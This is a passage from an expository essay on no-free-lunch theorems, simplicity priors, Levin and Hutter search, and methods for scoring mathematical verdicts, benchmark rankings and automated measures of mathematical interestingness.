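| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
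| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Both searches need 11/7 queries on average (about 1.57), and so do the other four orders. Choosing each query based on earlier results doesn't help here, because every result before the first 1 is a 0.

Now suppose that only 001, 011 and 111 can occur. Searching from the right takes one query every time, while searching from the left takes two on average. Searching from the right therefore takes three fewer queries in total on these functions, but it takes three more in total on the other four.

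### When the theorem applies

Two functions belong to the same block if they take each value equally often, so that one is a rearrangement of the other. In the example, 001, 010 and 100 form a block. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally well, on every measure of performance, exactly when the functions within each block are equally likely. This condition is called *block uniformity*.

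Different blocks can have different probabilities. If 001, 010 and 100 each have a probability of 30% and 111 has the remaining 10%, every order still takes 1.9 queries on average. The condition fails when only 001, 011 and 111 can occur, because 001 is possible but its rearrangement 010 isn't.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that 001 is more likely than 100. A search from the right finds the values 1, 0, 0 in that order only if the function is 001, and a search from the left does so only if it is 100. The search from the right is therefore more likely to produce this sequence, so it has a higher average score if the score rewards only that sequence.

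If all the functions that can occur are equally likely, the condition holds only for sets made up of whole blocks. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 possible sets of functions qualify. With four points, only 31 of 65,535 do, and the share keeps falling rapidly as points are added. But McDermott notes that nobody picks real problems by drawing a set of functions at random, so this count doesn't show that the theorem is irrelevant in practice.

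Igel and Toussaint also had a better argument. In many practical problems, neighbouring points have similar values, as when a slightly hotter oven gives a slightly darker loaf. Rearranging the values could put a very high one next to a very low one. If the set excludes functions that steep, it doesn't contain whole blocks, so some methods can do better than others.

*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) tested all 24 orders of searching four points on all 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each point. The results agreed with the no free lunch theorem. When Sroka built new test problems by adding and subtracting these functions, some orders did consistently better than others.

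### The fit between a method and its problems

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) treats the uniform average as a mathematical tool, without claiming that real problems are uniformly distributed. Wolpert thinks it more important that a method's performance is an *inner product*, the sum of its scores on all functions, each multiplied by that function's probability.

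Searching from the right gives the scores 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1 and 2, in the order of the table. If each function has probability 1/7, the expected score is 11/7. If the first three each have probability 1/3 and the others have none, it is 1. The method's scores stay the same when the probabilities change, so its performance depends on how well it suits the world those probabilities describe.

Wolpert and Macready argued that the non-uniform distribution of real problems doesn't by itself favour any search method. The functions 001, 011 and 111 favour a search from the right, while their mirror images, 100, 110 and 111, are just as far from uniform but favour a search from the left. Someone who knows only that the problems come from one of these two sets has no reason to start on either side. In a second theorem, Wolpert shows that all methods tie again if we average over every possible distribution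 of problems. To justify a method, we have to know what structure the problems have and build that knowledge into the method.

A good track record isn't enough either. Wolpert imagines two scientists choosing from the same list of learning methods. One picks the method that best predicted some data held back for testing, and the other picks the method that predicted it worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, their predictions about new cases are equally good. Wolpert can't imagine any scientist preferring the second approach, but he points out that preferring the first depends on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state formally. Trusting mathematical taste also depends on such an assumption if, as McAllister thinks, past successes shape that taste.

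We can also compare two methods one function at a time. Let method A query the left point, then the middle, then the right, and let method B query the middle, then the right, then the left. Their totals are equal, but A beats B by two queries on the function 100, while B never beats A by more than one. Wolpert speculates that differences like this might eventually justify some popular heuristics. They don't produce a winner in this example, because if method C queries the right, then the left, then the middle, B has the same advantage over C, and C has it over A.

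### A bias towards simple functions

Many critics of the theorem reply that we should expect simple functions more often than complicated ones. The *universal distribution* makes this precise by giving a function with Kolmogorov complexity K a probability proportional to 2^−K, so each extra bit in the function's shortest description halves its probability.

In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) defended using the universal distribution. They argued that if some unknown program generated the function, it is more natural to treat all programs alike than all functions alike. Choosing each bit of a program by tossing a coin gives approximately the universal distribution. A uniform distribution over functions gives nearly all its weight to functions with no pattern, from which no method could learn anything.

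Some evidence suggests that real problems have this bias. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) showed that many real data sets are far more compressible than random ones. They also found that GPT-3, and even untrained language models, assign higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones. These findings may help explain why one kind of model works on so many different tasks.

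Under the universal distribution, some search methods do have an advantage. Everitt and colleagues proved this for any large enough set of points by comparing two functions, each of which is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else:

1. Suppose there are 2^40 points, or about a trillion. If the first function has its 1 at the first point, a short program can describe it, and the program's length doesn't depend on the number of points.
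2. There are too few programs shorter than 39 bits to describe all the possible positions of the 1. So we can choose a second function whose shortest description has at least 39 bits.
3. If the first function's program is shorter than that, the first function is more likely than the second, although the two belong to the same block. Block uniformity therefore fails.

They proved the same when the score is the number of queries needed to find the highest value. But they also showed that, on this score, no computable search method can beat random search by more than a constant factor. For any computable method, a short program can simulate the method on every possible function and output one on which it finds the highest value last. The program's length stays the same as the set of points grows, so this function always has at least a fixed share of the probability. The method's average number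 of queries therefore grows in proportion to the number of points. Random search never needs more queries than there are points, so its average is at most a constant factor higher.

Everitt and colleagues extended this limit to methods that no program could carry out, using functions that are 0 everywhere except at one point. With a trillion points, specifying that point takes only about 40 bits, so these functions are all fairly simple. But a query that misses gives no hint of where to look next. If all positions are equally likely, every method needs about half a trillion queries on average. Testing Goldbach's conjecture one even number at a time is similar if we record only whether each number passes.

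The limit may not matter much in practice. Everitt and colleagues point out that the constant in their proof may be about 2^−100 for a method with a 100-bit program. With a trillion points to search, the proof then guarantees far less than one query, so two methods could still differ enormously. Still, the result shows that a function can be simple to describe but hard to search.

### Universal induction

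*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) applied the same kind of bias to prediction. Suppose a function on the numbers from 0 to 18 gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would expect it to give 0 for 0. But the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 also fits, and it gives 9 for 0. Among all the functions that fit, each of the 19 possible values at 0 is equally common.

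Experience with earlier functions doesn't help if we give every possible series of functions equal weight, because each possibility for the next function is equally common no matter how many we have seen. Ebtekar and colleagues concluded that any useful preference must start with something other than the data.

They didn't think an absolute preference for simplicity could fill this role, because what counts as simple depends on the description language. With a suitable language, any preference can be presented as a preference for short descriptions. They proposed preferring what is *accessible* from an "information vantage point", which includes all the data, software and other knowledge the predictor already has. *Hamlet* is a long text, for example, but someone who has a copy needs only a few words to point to it.

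Their ideal predictor combines the predictions of all possible programs, giving more weight to programs that are short given what is already available. They proved that its total error exceeds any rival's by at most a fixed amount plus the information about the data that is in the rival's program but not in the vantage point. A short program can't be expected to create such information, for much the same reason that computation and coin tosses can't create information about Chaitin's number Ω. They therefore argue that no realistic rival can do much better.

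In 2020 Wolpert answered an earlier argument of this kind by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. He said their argument simply assumed a particular distribution and showed that some methods do better under it, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems.

This reply doesn't fully answer the 2026 argument, because the new guarantee holds for every sequence of data, whatever the distribution. But the guarantee is only about how well the ideal predictor does relative to its realistic rivals. If the data have no pattern we can find, they will all predict badly, and Ebtekar and colleagues accept that they can't be sure the ideal predictor will be accurate. As Wolpert said, we still have to assume something about the world to expect accurate predictions.

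The ideal predictor is also not computable, and good prediction isn't the same as good search. A search method has to choose where to look, and even one that uses the universal distribution perfectly is slow on the needle functions.

### Running every program at once

The no-free-lunch theorem compares search methods by the number of queries they make, not by their computing time. If we measure time instead, and can quickly recognise a correct answer, there is a method that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor. Levin published it in 1973, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017).

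Levin's universal search runs all programs side by side and checks every answer they produce. A program of n bits gets a fraction 2^−n of the running time. If such a program finds and checks a correct answer in t steps, the universal search finds one within 2^n · t steps.

Levin's search is suitable for finding proofs because a program can check a proof quickly. If a statement has a proof, the search will find one, and for any computable heuristic, it is slower than that heuristic by at most a constant factor. The search has no built-in mathematical taste, but it runs every program, including any that imitates a great mathematician's taste.

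The constant factor makes the guarantee for Levin's search useless in practice. If a 100-bit program finds a proof in one second, Levin's search is only guaranteed to find one within 2^100 seconds, or about 4 × 10^22 years. A modern AI system takes up billions of bits, so its factor is far larger. For an n-bit program, the factor of 2^n counts as a constant, but a good heuristic is valuable because it spares us the search for the right program.

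*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a method for problems whose answers may be hard to check. It searches the proofs of a formal theory for programs that provably solve the problem within a given time limit, and it spends most of its time running the one with the shortest limit found so far. For large inputs, it takes about five times as long as the shortest such limit, provided the limit is quick to calculate. It also has a delay that is the same for every input but grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's bound on the delay is more than 10^300 steps.

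This method ignores any program that the theory can't prove correct. Even here, which program is best depends on the axioms, since a stronger theory might prove a faster program correct.

Hutter restricted the programs in this way to avoid the *speed-up theorem*, which Manuel Blum published in 1967. Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program. For some of these problems, every program that solves the problem has a faster alternative that takes at most the logarithm of its time on all but finitely many inputs. Where the first program takes a million steps, the second takes at most about 20. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on without end, but no program can list the whole series of improvements.

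A problem like this has no best program, even if we ignore constant factors. But Blum's problems are artificial. Endless improvements of this size are impossible when answers are quick to check, because Levin's search is at most a constant factor slower than any program.

### What carries over to mathematics

The black-box assumption fails for most mathematics, because a mathematician or a proof-search program reads the statement to be proved. A black-box search for whole numbers x and y such that x² = 3y² + 2 could test pairs forever without learning whether a solution exists. Someone who reads the equation can notice that a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, while the right-hand side leaves 2, so there is no solution. Wolpert and Macready themselves excluded methods such as branch and bound, which use the structure of partial solutions to discard many possibilities at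 once.

Averaging over every way of assigning truth values to statements also makes little sense, because most assignments would be contradictory. For example, they might make a statement and its negation both true. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore doesn't show that all heuristics for finding proofs are equally good, and one prover can be faster than another on every problem people care about.

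McDermott argues that general-purpose search methods may already suit the problems that interest people, because researchers keep the methods that work. Such a method could beat random search in every field where people use it. If the theorem applied, the method would do worse than random search only on other problems, which might be scrambled ones that nobody wants to solve. The same could be true in mathematics, where AI systems settled problems in geometry, algebra and number theory in 2026.

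If each of two methods is better on some kinds of problems, which one is better on average still depends on the choice of problems. Suppose one prover takes an hour on a typical problem in combinatorics and five hours on one in geometry, while another takes three hours on either. The first is faster on average if fewer than half the problems are in geometry, and slower if more than half are. Reading the problem statements doesn't remove this dependence, because the average still weights each kind of problem by how often it occurs.

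Choosing between answers that ZFC leaves open is more like the black-box case, except for refutable-if-false statements, which must be true if ZFC can't settle them. The theorems of ZFC are compatible with both the continuum hypothesis and its negation, much as the values already sampled in a search are compatible with any value at the next point. A reason to prefer one answer must come from outside ZFC. Believing that the universe of sets has some structure isn't enough, because an orderly universe and a rich one may lead to opposite answers.

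## How can two methods be compared when proof cannot check their answers?

Suppose two set theorists judge by taste, and one favours the continuum hypothesis while the other favours its negation. ZFC can't show which of them is right, because it neither proves nor refutes the hypothesis. This is the *judge problem*: a theory can't be used to score verdicts on statements that are independent of it.

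Refutable-if-false statements are a partial exception, because any that are independent of PA must be true. But PA can't prove that a statement is independent of it. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if PA proved that it has no proof of some statement, it would also prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. We therefore have to go beyond PA to find out which verdicts can't be checked by proof in PA.

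### Substitutes for a judge

One substitute is to record each method's verdicts now and score them when someone proves or refutes the statements. This only scores verdicts on statements that some accepted theory settles, so a method that is good at predicting what follows from ZFC would do well even if it were useless for everything else. Past verdicts on famous conjectures are also a biased sample, partly because popular statements get more attention and so tend to be settled sooner.

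It is quicker to ask questions whose answers the examiner knows but withholds. However, the person or program being tested may have seen the answers before. The examiner also needs a proof of each answer, so the questions again come from provable mathematics. And any false statements the examiner invents may look false, for instance because they are clumsier than the true ones.

We can use a stronger theory to score answers about some statements that a weaker one leaves open. ZFC, for example, proves Goodstein's theorem, which PA can't prove. But this favours methods that share the stronger theory's assumptions. A method based on a taste for rich universes is scored as right about the continuum hypothesis if we use forcing axioms, and as wrong if we use V = Ultimate L. The choice of theory matters less for refutable-if-false statements, since the natural strong theories that logicians have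 studied don't contradict each other about them.

The last substitute for proof is a claim's record of surviving attempts to refute it. *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) says that a method refutes a claim *with certainty* if it eventually rejects the claim whenever the claim is false and never rejects it when it is true. Scoring claims by how long they have survived such a method favours people who believe too easily. For example, the claim that π(x) is always below li(x) is false but has survived every direct check. Surviving a search for contradictions is even weaker evidence, because a consistent theory can prove falsehoods.

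Survival is a much better test if a method has to answer follow-up questions. No finite search can refute a bare "yes" or "no" about the twin prime conjecture. But Kelly and Schulte used a classical result about arithmetical truth, due to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, to show that a program can sometimes refute a theory with certainty even though no program can derive the theory's predictions. A version for arithmetic works like this:

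1. The method must give a verdict on every sentence of arithmetic. Whenever it denies that all numbers have some property, it must name an exception.
2. A program checks whether the verdicts fit together. Simple calculations must be right, a sentence and its negation must get opposite verdicts, and "every number has P" can be "true" only if the verdict on each single number is "true" as well. Each named exception must really get the verdict "false".
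3. If everything fits, all the verdicts are correct, because the truth of a complicated sentence depends only on the truth of simpler ones.
4. So if any verdict is wrong, there is a mismatch somewhere, and the program will find it.

For example, a method whose answer to the twin prime conjecture is "false" must also give a number with no twin primes beyond it, which any larger pair would refute, while a method whose answer is "true" must give a larger pair for any number we choose.

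Every computable method eventually fails this test, since no program lists all and only the truths of arithmetic. But we can't rank methods by how long they go before failing, because that depends on the order of the questions.

### Scoring the verdicts

Once we have chosen another way to check the answers, we can compare how many true statements each method accepts, what share of its accepted statements are false (its *error rate*), and how much time or computation it uses. If a method gives probabilities, we can also check its *calibration*, which is good if, for example, about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true.

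A method can be perfectly calibrated and still not help us decide which statements to believe. If 60 out of 100 statements are true, a method that gives every one a probability of 60% is an example. The *Brier score* penalises such uninformative probabilities. It is the average squared difference between each statement's probability and its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. The uninformative method scores 0.24. Suppose another method gives 90% to 50 of the statements, of which 45 are true, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are true. It is just as well calibrated, but it scores 0.15.

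The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who is 70% sure of a statement can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score, 0.30, by claiming to be certain.

None of these measures shows which of two methods is better overall. In an invented example, we apply a cautious method and a bold one to the same 100 statements, 60 of which are true, to decide which to accept.

| | Cautious | Bold |
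|---|---|---|
| Statements accepted | 20 | 60 |
| Truths found | 19 | 48 |
| Falsehoods accepted | 1 | 12 |
| Error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Hours used | 10 | 40 |
| Score if each falsehood costs 1 point | 18 | 36 |
| Score if each falsehood costs 5 points | 14 | −12 |

Each truth earns one point. The bold method scores higher than the cautious one if the penalty for a falsehood is below about 2.6 points, and lower if the penalty is above that. The cautious method also finds more truths per hour (1.9 against 1.2).

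The right penalty depends on what the method is for. If it suggests lemmas to try, a false suggestion may waste an afternoon, so the bold method is probably better. If it chooses axioms, one false axiom can lead to any number of false theorems.

### When one method dominates another

Some comparisons don't depend on a penalty. One method *dominates* another if it is no worse on every problem and better on at least one. The dominated method can't score higher overall, however we weight the problems.

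The textbook example is A*, a search method that finds the shortest route from a start to a goal. For each place it has reached, A* adds the length of the route so far to an estimate of the remaining length, called the heuristic. It then *expands* the place with the lowest total, meaning it looks at all the places one step further on. On a road map, the heuristic could be the straight-line distance to the goal, which is never more than the distance by road.

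Take two heuristics that never overestimate, and suppose that neither falls by more than the cost of a step when we take that step (a condition called *consistency*). Suppose also that one heuristic is larger than the other everywhere except at the goal, where both are zero. Then A* never expands more places with the larger heuristic:

1. Let C be the cost of the cheapest route. A* has to expand every place whose total is below C, and it never expands one whose total is above C.
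2. If A* expands a place when using the larger heuristic, the place's total is at most C.
3. With the smaller heuristic, the same place has a total below C, so A* has to expand it then too.

A* can expand more places with a larger heuristic than with a smaller one if the two heuristics are equal in some places. Holte (2010), in *Common Misconceptions Concerning Heuristic Search*, gives an example where A* expands four places with the smaller heuristic and may expand any number with the larger one. The larger heuristic raises the totals along the best route to exactly C, the same total as many useless places. Holte also points out that the method with the fewest expansions isn't always the fastest. In one set of experiments, the Fringe algorithm expanded more places than A* but ran 25–40% faster.

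Dominance often gives no answer, as rules for breaking ties show. *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (Fukunaga, 2026) compares nine standard rules and proves that none dominates another. For any two of them, each beats the other by an arbitrarily large margin on some problems. On one small grid, one rule expands 10 squares and another expands 27. Swapping the grid's rows and columns reverses the results.

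All of this concerns searches for something that exists. It could help us compare estimates of how much of a proof remains to be found, but not verdicts on a statement that has no proof.

### Counting changes of mind

*Formal learning theory* studies methods that draw conclusions from evidence as it comes in. It can compare methods even if they never indicate that their answer is final. One measure is the largest number of times a method might have to change its answer.

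We can compare the believe-until-refuted rule (the believer) with a doubter. The doubter answers "false" at first, switches to "true" if the first 100 tests find no counterexample, and switches back if one turns up later. For statements that can be refuted if they are false, the doubter also eventually settles on the right answer.

| Statement | Believer's changes | Believer is right for good from | Doubter's changes | Doubter is right for good from |
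|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | the start | 1 | test 100 |
| False, first counterexample at test 50 | 1 | test 50 | 0 | the start |
| False, first counterexample at test 200 | 1 | test 200 | 2 | test 200 |

Neither rule dominates the other in speed or in changes of mind. But the believer changes its answer at most once, while the doubter may have to change twice. *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte, 2001) considers a problem of the same form, whether there is a particle that experiments would eventually detect. It proves that denying the particle exists until someone detects it is the only method that is sure to reach the truth, is undominated in speed and has the fewest changes of mind in the worst case. For a refutable-if-false statement, this means denying that there is a counterexample until one appears.

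We look at the worst case because someone who kept trying to avoid dominated methods, judged by changes of mind, would never answer. A rule that gives no answer during the first 100 tests avoids a change whenever a counterexample appears in that time, so it dominates the believer on this measure. A rule that waits for 200 tests dominates that one, and so on. The worst case doesn't determine how long to wait either. In a later introduction, *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, Schulte (2005) explains that minimising changes of mind determines which generalisation to adopt, but not when to adopt it.

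This justification for the believe-until-refuted rule doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it is modest, because the worst case treats every pattern of passes and failures as possible, while any particular statement has only one. If most of the statements we meet have early counterexamples, the doubter will usually do better. For statements like the twin prime conjecture, no computable method is sure to settle on the right answer every time, so there is no worst case to compare.

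### Combining many tests

When neither method dominates, it is tempting to run many tests and combine the results. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that shows why this is difficult. If we treat each test as a voter that ranks at least three methods, no rule can turn every possible combination of two or more test rankings into one overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

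- If every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two.
- No single test always decides the result.

Majority voting across criteria, for instance, can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a cycle in a large test of language models. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and shortness of answers, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and shortness. Cycles like this occurred in 51 of the 57 subjects examined.

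Averaging the models' ranks avoids cycles but violates the second condition. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding another model reversed the order of two models already in the ranking.

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every combination of rankings, but real tests may not produce every combination. Suppose we can line up the methods from the most cautious to the boldest, and each test ranks methods lower the further they are from some point on the line. Majority voting among the tests then can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures for this kind of pattern and found that it held in all subjects for 1,426 of them.

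Arrow's theorem also assumes that we know only how the methods rank on each test. If we have numerical scores, we can average them, but then we have to decide how many hours of computing time one extra truth is worth. We also have to choose the tests. In the extreme case where we average over all possible problems, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that the methods tie.

The choice of tests can matter more than their weights. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of language models based on six tests, two of which measured nearly the same thing. Removing one of those two dropped the top model to fourth place. According to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), two tests of coding agents ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs of eight entries differently. Scoring both tests by a similar rule reduced this to 6, so most of the disagreement came from something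 other than the scoring rule, such as the choice of tasks.

Some rankings change little when the criteria are weighted differently. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking work, tripling the weight of any one category of criteria moved no model by more than one place. We can only learn whether a ranking is stable by trying different weights, so a fair report should give the range of weights for which its ranking holds.

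### Programs that look for interesting mathematics

Programs that invent concepts and conjectures need a stand-in for mathematical taste, because most of what they could produce is dull. Researchers can change the stand-in while keeping everything else the same.

The early programs weren't tested this way. AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s, started with 115 simple concepts and arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. It had 242 heuristics and chose its next task by a weighted sum of the reasons for finding the task interesting. But Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, point out that users could make AM treat a concept as interesting by naming it. Of the 43 heuristics that judged concepts, 33 based a concept's interest on the interest of something else. It is therefore hard to tell how much of AM's success came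 from its heuristics and how much from the user.

Graffiti, a program by Siemion Fajtlowicz, conjectured inequalities between properties of graphs (networks of points and lines). Under one of its rules, it kept a new inequality only if it gave a sharper bound than the existing ones for at least one stored graph. HR, another program, by Simon Colton and his colleagues, scored concepts on measures such as novelty and how few steps it took to build them.

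*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of measures of interestingness. Each measure guided the same program, with the same ways of building new concepts and the same theorem prover, in 60-second runs. The score was the number of items the program found from an answer key, which for number theory contained 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems based on a textbook. The researchers tried three starting points.

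| Measure of interestingness | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | A number system with 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR: few building steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Five HR measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Written by GPT-4o, average | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Evolved by FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved by EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

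FunSearch and EvoAbstract repeatedly used a language model to improve the best measures found so far. EvoAbstract also saved useful pieces of code to reuse. It did better than FunSearch from one starting point and worse from two, so neither method was consistently better. A single HR measure did better than an equal mixture of five, which shows that adding criteria can make a measure of interest less effective.

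The large lead of the evolved measures is less impressive than it looks, because both methods selected measures by how many items from the answer key they found, and the final score used the same key. The HR measures were not selected using the key. A fairer test would score all the measures on a different textbook. Scoring with the key also gives a program no credit for finding anything new, such as a beautiful theorem missing from the book.

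Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared measures with mathematicians' own choices. The contributors to Lean's main library, Mathlib, list the main results of each file. Gangloff kept the theorems and the lists fixed and varied the method of predicting which theorems were on them. The score is the chance that a method ranks a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same field, so guessing gives 50%:

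- the length of the proof compared with the statement: 69%
- the length of the longest chain of earlier results behind the theorem: 73%
- a language model from 2024 that saw only the statement: 76%
- a weighted combination of features of the statement and the proof: 78%
- that combination and the language model together: 81%

Gangloff also checked whether the methods were just recalling famous results. The task this time was to predict which results would appear in a paper's introduction. Both the weighted features and the language model did better on 1,418 papers posted after the release of the language models than on older papers, so memory doesn't explain their success.

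Two of Gangloff's other findings are discouraging for judging statements that have no proof. First, much of the useful information comes from the proofs. In the test on older papers, features of the statement alone scored 53%, barely better than guessing. Second, the features were poor at distinguishing a theorem from close variants of it. Using them identified the real theorem 33% of the time, compared with 21% for a random choice, and even that gain seemed to come from patterns in how a language model wrote the variants.

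None of these experiments tested whether taste is a guide to truth. The theorems in Gangloff's experiment all had proofs, and Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the program they used credit for stating Goldbach's conjecture, whether or not the conjecture is true.

### A test of aesthetic judgement

A researcher could test that directly, using ZFC to score statements that PA can't prove:

1. Logicians write 1,000 new pairs of statements about numbers, each with one true and one false statement of similar length and style. In half the pairs, PA proves the true statement. In the other half, ZFC proves it and PA doesn't. ZFC refutes all the false ones.
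2. Mathematicians who haven't seen the proofs judge the pairs. One group says which statement in each pair is more beautiful. A separate group gives the probability that each statement is the true one, so that rating beauty doesn't influence their estimates. Everyone skips statements they recognise.
3. The researcher compares the choices based on beauty with simple rivals, such as always choosing the shorter statement, and with a language model released before anyone wrote the pairs.
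4. Before looking at the results, the researcher publishes the scoring rules and the range of penalties to try.
5. The main score is the share of pairs in which the more beautiful statement is the true one. With 500 pairs of each kind, luck alone would usually keep this between about 46% and 54%.
6. The researcher also checks whether adding the beauty ratings to the second group's probabilities improves their Brier score on pairs that weren't used to decide how to combine the two.

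The first step would be the hardest, because logicians know few natural statements that ZFC proves and PA doesn't. They would have to construct most of the statements for the comparison, and constructed statements may not appeal to anyone's taste.

If mathematicians could use beauty to pick out the truth only when PA had a proof, that would suggest they were detecting what follows from familiar axioms. If they did equally well when PA had no proof, their taste would have led them to truths that PA can't prove, although they might have learned that taste from ZFC.

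The same test can't score statements that ZFC leaves open. The researcher could still record people's judgements of these statements and wait for mathematicians to agree on a new axiom that settles some of them. But if mathematicians chose that axiom partly for its beauty, a good score would show only that the people judging the statements share the mathematicians' taste.
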